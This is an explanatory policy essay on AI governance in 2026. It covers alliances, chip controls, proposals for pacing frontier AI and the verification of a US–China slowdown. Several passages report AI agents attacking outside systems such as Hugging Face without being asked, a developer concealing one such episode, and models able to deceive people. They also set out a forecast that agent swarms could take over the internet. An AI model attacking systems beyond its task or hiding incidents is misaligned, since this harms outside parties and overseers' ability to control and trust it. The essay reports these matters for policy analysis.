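Some countries want to cooperate partly as insurance against the United States. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said in January 2026 that like-minded democracies were working together on AI so they would not have to choose "between hegemons and hyperscalers". Hyperscalers are the largest cloud companies, nearly all of them American or Chinese.

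*Reducing global imbalances in AI* (2026), by T7, a group of research institutes that advises the G7, points out that a few providers can restrict or withdraw access to AI. It proposes shared or jointly governed infrastructure, binding rights of access, and clauses that keep services running in a crisis. Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) favours pooling public technology with other countries and calls self-sufficiency hopeless. Both documents are about dependence on foreign providers in general, so a country that follows their advice would be better protected against American as well as Chinese pressure.

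The obvious objection is that middle powers lack frontier models. The Financial Times reported in mid-2026 that advisers to Andy Burnham, then about to become Britain's prime minister, wanted to move away from a "US-centric" AI strategy. UnHerd (2026) asked whom they wanted to turn to, since America and China dominate the field.

Middle powers such as the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea have leverage over chips, and could in theory refuse to sell tools and memory for data centres whose owners skip safety tests. But they are unlikely to use that leverage against the United States, even to enforce a rule they support. All three rely on American forces for their defence, the Dutch company ASML's machines contain important American parts, and Washington claims authority over goods made with American technology.

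### Tariffs, chip rules and trade with China

The United States asks its allies for help while giving them reasons to distrust it. In 2025 it imposed tariffs of 15% on most goods from the EU, Japan and South Korea. In January 2026 Trump threatened eight European countries with further tariffs in a dispute over Greenland. They included Britain, which had signed the Pax Silica declaration a month earlier, and the Netherlands. He withdrew the threat within days, but a government that restricts its own companies for the sake of an alliance will remember the threat.

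The White House's *National Security Strategy* (2025) criticises past leaders for letting allies "offload the cost of their defense onto the American people" and expresses distrust of international institutions. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica*, written before the EU signed, argues that the strategy treats a fragmented Europe as easier for Washington to manage. If so, the Netherlands has a stronger position inside a common European policy than in a bilateral deal about ASML.

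American chip rules cause similar trouble. Singapore signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November 2026, and the next day Washington issued a rule requiring licences for advanced chips going to most companies there. Suspected smuggling through Singapore was a decent reason for the rule, but it shows that signing gives a country little protection from American controls. Washington has also licensed H200 sales to China while asking allies to restrict their own exports.

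Some EU members also fear that the San Francisco Declaration's broad terms could limit their freedom to set technology policy and regulate, according to ifeng. That concern is understandable, because one of the five working groups is about "pro-innovation" policy. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* reported that nearly three dozen countries had also signed a separate declaration on regulatory policy. Washington could use the supply-chain pact to press Europe to weaken its AI rules.

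China can also punish countries that cooperate. In September 2025 the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands, because it feared losing technology and production. Beijing blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, and European carmakers soon ran short of simple chips. The Dutch government suspended its order in November. Washington had meanwhile made its own truce with Beijing, suspending its rule on subsidiaries of restricted companies, which would have covered Nexperia. The dispute damaged Nexperia and left the Dutch with a court case.

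To persuade members to bear such risks, an alliance would need a fund to compensate them or a promise to retaliate together. The mutual defence Amodei proposes is largely military and technological, and Pax Silica's working groups have not yet produced such a fund or promise.

### American refusal of shared safety commitments

The Trump administration has refused most shared safety commitments since the Paris summit in 2025. That September, Kratsios told the United Nations that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". In early 2026 the administration also declined to back the second International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence on AI's dangers. Some thirty countries, including China, supported the report.

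On 2 September 2026, all members of the G20, a group of large economies that includes China and Russia, agreed on restraint in AI regulation by endorsing the American "Carolina Principles". Under the principles, governments should regulate AI within existing sectors and avoid creating new regulators, according to The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026). Forkast reported that the principles also reject the need for harmonised global legal systems. The G20's leaders are due to review the principles in Florida in December.

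China's signature complicates the usual argument that it is an unbeatable rival that would exploit any common rule, since it would be odd for Washington to seek such a rival's agreement on how to regulate AI. The principles were presumably easy for everyone to sign because they are non-binding and would have governments do less. TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026) noted that major differences over oversight and safety remained. At the same meeting, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an industry-funded body for AI like the one that supervises American stockbrokers.

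### The Manchester Compact

Britain takes over the G20 presidency for 2027 and wants to use it for safety. Burnham had presented the country as an honest broker in September, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*. On 30 November he told a parliamentary committee that AI might soon improve itself with little or no human involvement, and called for a "Manchester Compact". The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists its four guardrails:

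- People can direct AI, notice when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The AI Security Institute will publish proposed international standards before the Florida summit, and Burnham has offered its expertise to other countries. He wants the compact because he is concerned about loss of control, and he wants to negotiate it in a group that includes China, which distinguishes it from a coalition against Beijing. However, Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), summarising a Politico analysis, reports that he hopes to unite rich countries around common standards.

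The same analysis compares his plan with Gordon Brown's work on financial regulation after the 2008 crisis. In 2009, the G20 created a board to coordinate financial standards that were not legally binding, and governments then wrote many of them into national law. Standards from a respected testing institute could spread in the same way. But Brown's colleagues had just watched their banks fail. AI has caused no comparable loss, and the country with the leading developers says it does not want common rules.

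Britain endorsed the Carolina Principles three months before calling for the compact. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government will seek international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law. That avoids putting British companies at a disadvantage, but it also means Britain is asking others to accept duties it has not yet imposed at home. Britain can argue that existing regulators could apply the new standards.

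The guardrails would place little burden on developers. They set no limit on training, and much of their content resembles California's existing requirements and the G7 code. If both China and the United States accepted them, Mike Johnson's fear of the United States losing its edge would hardly apply. Checking compliance would be the main difficulty. Under the four sentences published so far, "independent experts can check" could mean either that a foreign inspector visits a Chinese laboratory or that a company hires a friendly auditor.

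### Why chips have been easier than safety

Fear of China has so far produced much more cooperation on supply chains than on safety. Even there, the measures that stop sales are mostly national rules. The Dutch and Japanese controls on chipmaking tools, for example, came from private pressure and separate negotiations. Pax Silica has added declarations, working groups and a promised fund.

The EU's AI Act gives many democracies shared, binding safety rules. It covers 27 countries and applies to American companies that sell there. The European Commission proposed it in 2021, before the United States restricted chip exports to China. The main aim was to protect people's safety and rights within a single market, and rivalry with China played little part.

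Incentives explain the difference. A supply-chain pact offers members money, chips or protection, and most of its costs come later. A safety rule immediately imposes costs on a few powerful companies, nearly all of them in the United States, for a benefit that everyone shares. Washington can therefore benefit from leading supply-chain pacts, and it loses little if it blocks safety rules.

China cannot be the whole reason for that refusal. The Trump administration also opposes international regulation on principle, and the first Trump administration was wary of a democratic AI group in 2020, before there was a chatbot industry to protect. Fear of China probably makes the refusal easier to defend, but a president who was not worried about China might still reject a common safety standard.

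Countries that already track chips together could still use their shared supply chains to promote safety if a later government wanted to. They could ask buyers what they do with the chips, and require safety tests from anyone who orders enough to train a frontier model. None of the five working groups announced in San Francisco has that task.

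## September to December 2026: proposals to slow down without losing the lead

In a letter on 28 July 2026, more than 1,300 employees from all the major AI developers asked the US government to build the option to slow AI down, but they did not ask for an immediate slowdown. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, divides the letter into three claims: the companies are close to fully automating AI research, doing so would carry serious risks, and the option to "pace" that research is a good way to deal with those risks.

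Less than seven weeks later, Dario Amodei called for AI development to be slowed. In January he had warned that AI could threaten humanity's existence, but thought that slowing it was basically impossible because autocracies would carry on if democracies held back (Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei pide que se frene el desarrollo de la IA*). China was no less of a rival by September, but Amodei had changed his mind about the danger.

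### Faster research and agents that attacked outside systems

The first of Amodei's two reasons was speed. He wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was getting better at building the next generation of AI. Leicht and Singer (2026) are a little more cautious in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, a discussion for the Carnegie Endowment. They say that researchers find their models helping them to develop better ones faster and faster, and that some see this as the beginning of recursive self-improvement. Either way, there is less time for safety work. If evaluators need three months to understand a model and its successor arrives after two, the model is out of date before they finish.

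Amodei's other reason was the incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the platform Hugging Face and other systems without being asked to. Anthropic and Meta have disclosed milder cases of their own. Amodei accepted that nobody was hurt and that the damage was small, but he worried about the same behaviour in more capable agents. He thought that in 6 to 12 months a swarm of them might be able to take over the entire internet, at a cost of perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars. He gave no calculation for this forecast, which may well be too pessimistic. But the case for slowing down depends only on the weaker claim that agents' power is growing faster than their reliability.

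He also explained what people could do with the extra time, a question he thought had defeated earlier proposals for a pause. The models of 2023 were too weak to deceive people or act coherently on their own, so researchers could learn little from them about controlling stronger systems. The models of 2026 can do both, and he called them "an almost endless gold mine of insight".

### The three steps of September

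Amodei's plan begins with *embedded evaluators*, outside specialists to whom every frontier company would give roughly the access its own employees have. They would check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. He compares them to the supervisors who work inside some banks. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic immediately committed to this and promised that the evaluators could publish their findings without its editorial control. In October, Anthropic gave this access to six people from METR. It cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions.

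Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to the comparison with banking because banks listen to their supervisors under threat of government punishment, and METR has no such power. That seems right, but a critical report from METR could still hurt a company that is about to go public, as Anthropic is. METR would have this influence only as long as the company chose to give its evaluators access.

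In the second step, companies in democracies would agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Amodei ties the size of the slowdown to the lead over China, but he also writes that coordinated pacing need not sacrifice that lead. Both can be true only if something else lengthens the lead while the slowdown shortens it.

Restrictions on China are meant to make a slowdown possible without losing the lead. Amodei asked Washington to block sales of powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad (Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). He also wanted action against unauthorised distillation and better security at AI companies. He expected these measures to "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years", in a passage quoted in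 Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026). Without them, the current lead would allow much less than the year or two of delay he hoped for.

The last step is coordination with authoritarian governments. Amodei would begin with agreements that suit everyone, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, complains that in a television interview Amodei would call only this treaty feasible, and that Amodei has no evidence for implying that Chinese developers ignore alignment. Shultz also disputes the claim that American companies are "carefully preventing" such risks, given how many incidents they have had. A ban on AI-made bioweapons would be well worth having, but it would not restrict which models either country trains or how fast.

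### Why rivals cannot simply agree to slow down

American antitrust law is a serious obstacle to the second step. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements between companies that restrain trade, and a promise by competitors to release better products more slowly looks a lot like such an agreement. Companies risk heavy fines, executives risk prison, and customers can sue for three times their losses.

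Good intentions may not be a defence under antitrust law. In 1978 an engineers' association argued before the US Supreme Court that it had stopped its members from bidding against each other on price because price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The court rejected this defence because Congress had already decided in favour of competition.

Companies run less antitrust risk by agreeing on how to test a model than by agreeing on when to train the next one, since industries often write common technical standards. The government support that Amodei wants could come through the Defense Production Act, which lets the president approve voluntary agreements between competitors and gives them a defence against antitrust claims. The president would have to want the agreement, and Leicht and Singer report that some people think Trump could instead use antitrust law to stop the companies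 from coordinating.

Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's appeal for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". The suspicion is understandable, because companies that agreed to train fewer models would save a great deal of money while still selling the ones they had. Slower progress at the frontier might also protect the leading companies from newcomers. These incentives do not mean that slowing down would be unsafe or insincere, but they are a good reason for a public body, rather than the companies, to set the pace. A law passed by Congress would also remove most of the antitrust problem, because the companies would be obeying a statute rather than conspiring with each other.

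### The five legislative principles of November

Amodei turned to legislation in his next essay, published on 30 November. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlines a federal law with five elements:

1. Companies assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents to the public.
2. Government agencies, or organisations they license, test frontier models.
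3. Embedded evaluators work inside every frontier company.
4. A speed limit prevents full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors without human involvement or understanding.
5. The law paces the frontier as a whole. Amodei favours holding back models that reach certain levels of ability without matching improvements in safety and security.

The government could block a model's release, or its training and use inside the company, if the danger to the public were unacceptable. Much of this resembles the testing rules he proposed in June. The most original part is the speed limit, which would require a company that had finished a significantly more capable model to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future ones. A government agency could lengthen the wait.

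The cost of waiting depends on how much the new model helps. Suppose that it would make research *k* times as fast as the old model does, and that the company must wait *w* days to use it. Researchers lose (*k* − 1)*w* days' worth of work at the old speed. Once they have the new model they can make this up *k* times as fast, so the delay is

*w*(1 − 1/*k*)

The table gives the delay, in days, from a single new model.

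| How much faster the new model makes research | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 1 | 5 | 8 |
| 1.5 times | 5 | 20 | 30 |
| 2 times | 7 | 30 | 45 |
| 4 times | 11 | 45 | 68 |

A waiting period has the advantage of barely slowing a company while AI contributes little to research, and slowing it most when each model greatly speeds up work on the next. It would also let evaluators examine a model before it helped develop its successor. But the rule would apply only to models with *significantly* greater abilities, so a company might avoid it by improving its models in many small steps.

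Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates the total effect. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress. If the wait began in January 2027 and covered every small improvement, which he calls a generous assumption, it would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These figures are medians of very wide ranges. At face value, an American waiting period would use up about a quarter of an eight-month lead by the first milestone and roughly half by the second. Even by a critic's figures, then, the United States could adopt this rule without China's agreement and still keep a lead.

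Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. Lifland thinks this would delay the two milestones by about two and four weeks if the company kept to it throughout. Anthropic also postponed one round of pretraining, the long first stage of building a model, by six weeks. According to Lifland's model, that delays dangerous abilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research carried on. He thinks the true figure is slightly higher. A six-week delay to pretraining can therefore slow progress much less than a two-week wait, even if it attracts more attention.

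Amodei also wants any federal law to set only minimum standards, so that states can go further in most areas, and he opposes weakening companies' liability for harm. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with both points. He summarises Amodei's answer to the objection that China will catch up as saying that there are other ways to slow China down, that the fear of China has to be weighed against the need for safety, and that America is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. The other ways are the three chip bills that leaders in Congress have attached to the annual defence bill.

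### Why Amodei rejects a pause

Amodei still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that he believes companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if he no longer believed that.

The first reason is a strong argument against an American pause, but not against one that China also observed. The second counts against any delay, including his own. He feels it personally because his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. Supporters of pacing have to accept that some people will die because a treatment came late, and argue that the lower risk is worth it. How much delay is worth it depends mostly on the third reason, because someone who thinks safety needs one more year will choose a very different delay from someone who thinks it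 needs ten.

### Washington keeps the half about China

Amodei had some support from his competitors. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company was considering a slowdown, according to Gibson (2026), in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*. OpenAI had just delayed the launch of its Astra model to strengthen its safeguards. Still, Leicht and Singer point out that not every frontier developer agreed, and that the risk could remain almost as high if one major company carried on.

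The government was much less receptive. Johnson ruled out a moratorium, and Trump pointed to America's advantage over China, as ChinaTechNews' *China Pushes Back Against Anthropic CEO's Call to Curb Its AI* (2026) reported. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said at a Breitbart News event that it was critical to keep the lead. He wanted technology companies to do more about public concern over how new data centres affect people living nearby.

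In the passage Bauschard quotes, Amodei explicitly agreed with Bessent when he warned about a Chinese lead. Two months later, the Treasury helped to write the rule that limits Chinese companies' use of American chips in foreign data centres, one of the measures Amodei had asked for. The administration has therefore adopted part of his plan for slowing China but almost none of his plan for slowing America. Presenting the two plans together always carried this risk, because a politician who dislikes regulation can accept the argument about China and ignore the rest. American companies would then keep racing, with a longer lead.

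Trump did get the companies to make a promise. On 29 September he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers of control:

- A company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and makes sure that they do not break into other systems.
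- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that staff fix the problems it finds.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator does the same.
- Independent members of the company's board receive reports from all of them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. The accord says that laws might eventually make sense, but it creates no legal duties or penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the matter as more or less settled.

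Amodei can fairly claim that the outside auditor brings the other companies closer to his first step. The accord does not limit how fast anyone trains models, and the companies would still need legal protection to discuss such limits at their meetings. On the same day, Basu writes, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began attacking outside systems. If the accord had been in force then, the outside auditor and the board might have heard those warnings, but it would not have forced them to act.

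### The argument that the lead is far too short

The AI Futures Project supports most of Amodei's legislative principles but thinks his plan is too weak. Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, because nobody is within a year or two of knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence. The American lead is much shorter than that, so America cannot gain enough time by itself, and an international agreement is probably necessary.

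He proposes that the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a slowdown. If that failed and Beijing seemed determined to race, the United States would resume research "as slowly as possible without losing to China" and look for ways to slow China too. This fallback is close to Amodei's plan. The two differ mainly over whether to try the pause and negotiations or the fallback first.

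Lifland's order would leave negotiators little time, because they would have to finish before China closed the American lead, which it could do in about eight months. New START, the 2010 treaty on American and Russian nuclear weapons, took about a year to negotiate, even though the two countries had decades of practice and an earlier treaty to copy. The first agreements to limit strategic weapons took two and a half years. Beijing would also have a reason to prolong the talks while it caught up.

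Amodei's order has a different weakness. If restrictions on China tighten for a year before a deal is seriously offered, Beijing may conclude that the deal is another restriction. And if Lifland is right about how long alignment takes, even a two-year lead would run out before the work was done. Someone who shares Lifland's estimate should prefer attempting a deal, even with poor odds, to a unilateral slowdown that is sure to be too short, while someone who shares Amodei's optimism has less reason to risk the lead. There is currently no good way to find out which estimate is better, because no one has aligned a superintelligence or knows what doing so would involve.

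The two also disagree about what to limit. Amodei would hold back models until they are safe enough for their abilities. Lifland prefers a cap on the compute companies may use for AI research, partly because judging whether a model is safe enough is contentious. He still accepts that the government should be able to block dangerous models, since the alternative is to trust companies to weigh risks to the public against their own profits.

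### Beijing's reply

China's foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's September essay as fearmongering, and Stan reported that Beijing called it a Cold War script. Chinese commentators focused on the restrictions. Xiang Ligang, a technology analyst, told Global Times that Amodei contradicted himself by admitting that pacing needs China's cooperation while seeking to slow China and widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University thought Amodei wanted to protect Anthropic from cheap Chinese open-weight models. Liu Shaoshan, a Shenzhen researcher who once worked with Amodei, said that companies gain influence and higher valuations when people believe their technology will decide the fate of nations.

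Some of these experts' criticism is fair, even though a state newspaper picked them. Under Amodei's plan, China would face tighter limits on chips and models from the start, and in return would be invited to negotiate when it was further behind.

The official reaction also hid some agreement, since China's own AI safety framework, published two days after Amodei's essay, gave similar warnings. Leicht and Singer think China's rejection reflects its rivalry with America more than a settled view, and that its position could change as Chinese companies find dangerous behaviour in their own models.

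China's position had not changed by December. Gao Wen, one of China's most senior computer scientists, said on 2 December that "development is paramount". Someone who holds that view could still accept tests, emergency plans or a ban on particular uses, because these are compatible with rapid development, but would be unlikely to accept a slowdown, especially one proposed by an American company.

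Salib's legal article *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026) starts from the same problem, that China will not sign an agreement that keeps it in second place permanently. It argues that the United States should threaten to throttle China's AI development, then offer to drop that threat in return for a slowdown on both sides. Amodei wants restrictions to lengthen the lead, whereas Salib would bargain with them, so Washington would have to be willing to give them up. An American president might find that hard to defend at home. The offer may also appeal less to Beijing than it once did, because Beijing has already turned away most of the Nvidia chips that Washington was prepared to sell it. A threat to tighten controls on chipmaking tools would probably worry Beijing more, but Dutch and Japanese officials would have to help carry it out.

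### US–China talks from 2024 to Shenzhen

The US and Chinese governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 but announced no result. On 16 November that year, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Peru and agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. This was the two leaders' first promise to each other on AI. Neither side gave up much, since neither wanted to hand over that decision, and the agreement included no way to check compliance. Still, it showed that they could agree on a limit when each saw the same danger to itself.

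Xi's state visit to Washington in late September 2026 gave US and Chinese officials another opportunity to discuss AI. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged them to use that month's AI dialogue to define their most urgent safety concerns, share research and begin to explore pacing. They achieved something more modest, a hotline through which the two countries can report AI incidents. The White House announced it, and Amodei welcomed it in his second essay.

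Such a channel could be valuable. If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese hospital's network on their own, officials in Beijing might take this for a deliberate attack and retaliate, unless someone in Washington could quickly explain what had happened. But officials in Washington can only report what they know, and Nolan writes that OpenAI kept quiet about one episode involving its agents until outside researchers found it. China has also left American calls unanswered in a crisis. In February 2023, its defence minister declined to speak to his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

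The hotline does not slow anything down, though, and Trump rejected the idea of combining the two countries' AI efforts.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Some reports afterwards spoke of "minimum guardrails" for AI, while Trump continued to reject global rules. Both positions are possible if the guardrails are a few bilateral promises like those made in Peru. But without details of which models the guardrails cover, what developers may not do, or who would check, the phrase is only a statement of intent. Comments soon afterwards also suggest that the leaders reached no agreement about the speed of AI development. On 30 November Amodei gave the White House credit for the September hotline, and the next day Lifland wrote that America had yet to negotiate a slowdown deal. New American limits on renting chips to Chinese companies took effect on the day of the summit, so Washington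 was still adding restrictions rather than trading them away.

### What checking a slowdown would require

If both countries agreed to slow down, each would want proof that the other was doing so. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* cites nuclear arms control as evidence that rivals can get such proof without trusting each other. For 13 years under a 1987 missile treaty, American inspectors watched the gates of a Soviet missile factory, and Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. New START allowed each side 18 inspections a year.

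AI is harder to inspect than missiles, and how much harder depends on what the agreement limits. The table lists what inspectors would need to know, from easiest to hardest to verify.

| What inspectors need to know | How they might find out | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| How many advanced chips a country has, and where | Factory and customs records, satellite images, electricity use | A reliable count, since nobody knows how many chips smugglers have moved |
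| What the declared chips are doing | Secure records kept by the chips, spot checks | Tools that both governments trust |
| Whether companies use new models for AI research | Embedded evaluators, interviews with staff | A right to enter the other country's companies |
| Whether researchers have found much better methods | Whistleblowers, spies | Anything that inspectors could count |

Declared chips are the most promising place to start. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips should occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training. An inspector could later check that the snapshots matched the company's account of its work, on computers that both sides trusted. The inspector would not have to examine every chip. If 1% of a country's declared chips were taking part in a forbidden training run, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of them with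 a probability of

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰

or about 95%. The sample would be the same size whether the country had a hundred thousand chips or ten million. This assumes that a check on a guilty chip always reveals the violation, which no one has yet demonstrated between hostile governments.

Sampling cannot detect chips that a government has not declared, and estimates of smuggling into China vary so widely that America would start with a very poor idea of the true total. A large secret site would be hard to hide, because 100,000 H100-class chips need about 140 megawatts and cooling to match, and satellites can see power lines and cooling equipment. But satellite images cannot show whether a known data centre is serving customers or training a forbidden model.

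These difficulties favour caps on compute, because inspectors can find and count machines. Amodei's waiting period would be harder to check because it restricts what researchers do with a finished model, and from outside, a model writing code for its successor looks much like one writing code for a bank. Embedded evaluators could see the difference inside Anthropic, but it is hard to imagine Beijing letting METR into DeepSeek on those terms, or Washington letting Chinese evaluators read OpenAI's internal messages. The waiting period may therefore work well as an American law but badly in a treaty, where Lifland's compute caps have a clear advantage. However, better methods let a company do more with the same compute, so a cap would have to keep falling to hold progress at a steady pace.

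Inspections can also reveal the secrets each side most wants to keep. A Chinese inspector who learned how an American company trains its models could help China catch up, and an American who learned the location of every Chinese data centre would have a list of targets. Researchers therefore want tools that prove one fact, such as the amount of compute in a training run, and reveal nothing else. Leicht and Singer call the science behind these tools "nascent" and say it is not yet clear what is technically possible.

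America can tolerate imperfect verification because it is ahead. If both countries promised to halve their pace and China secretly carried on at full speed, China would need 16 months to erase an eight-month lead. Inspectors who took a year to catch the cheating would still catch it in time. China has no such margin, because American cheating would widen the gap. Beijing therefore has reason to demand the stricter inspections, although American officials usually present cheating as a Chinese problem.

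The governments would also need to agree on how to respond to a violation. A country that discovers one has to be able to act before the other country gains much from it, for instance by resuming its own training or cutting off supplies. Without an agreed response, a government might see proof of cheating and do nothing, because admitting that the deal had failed would be embarrassing.

Most of this does not have to wait for a treaty. IFP recommends that Washington use its AI dialogue with Beijing to write joint guidelines on rapid gains in AI ability and to prepare ways of verifying them. It also wants countries with national AI institutes to develop the technical tools together. They could start by testing a chip-counting system at one data centre in each country. Beijing would have to declare any smuggled Nvidia chips in its data centre, so the negotiators would probably have to promise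 not to ask how China obtained them.
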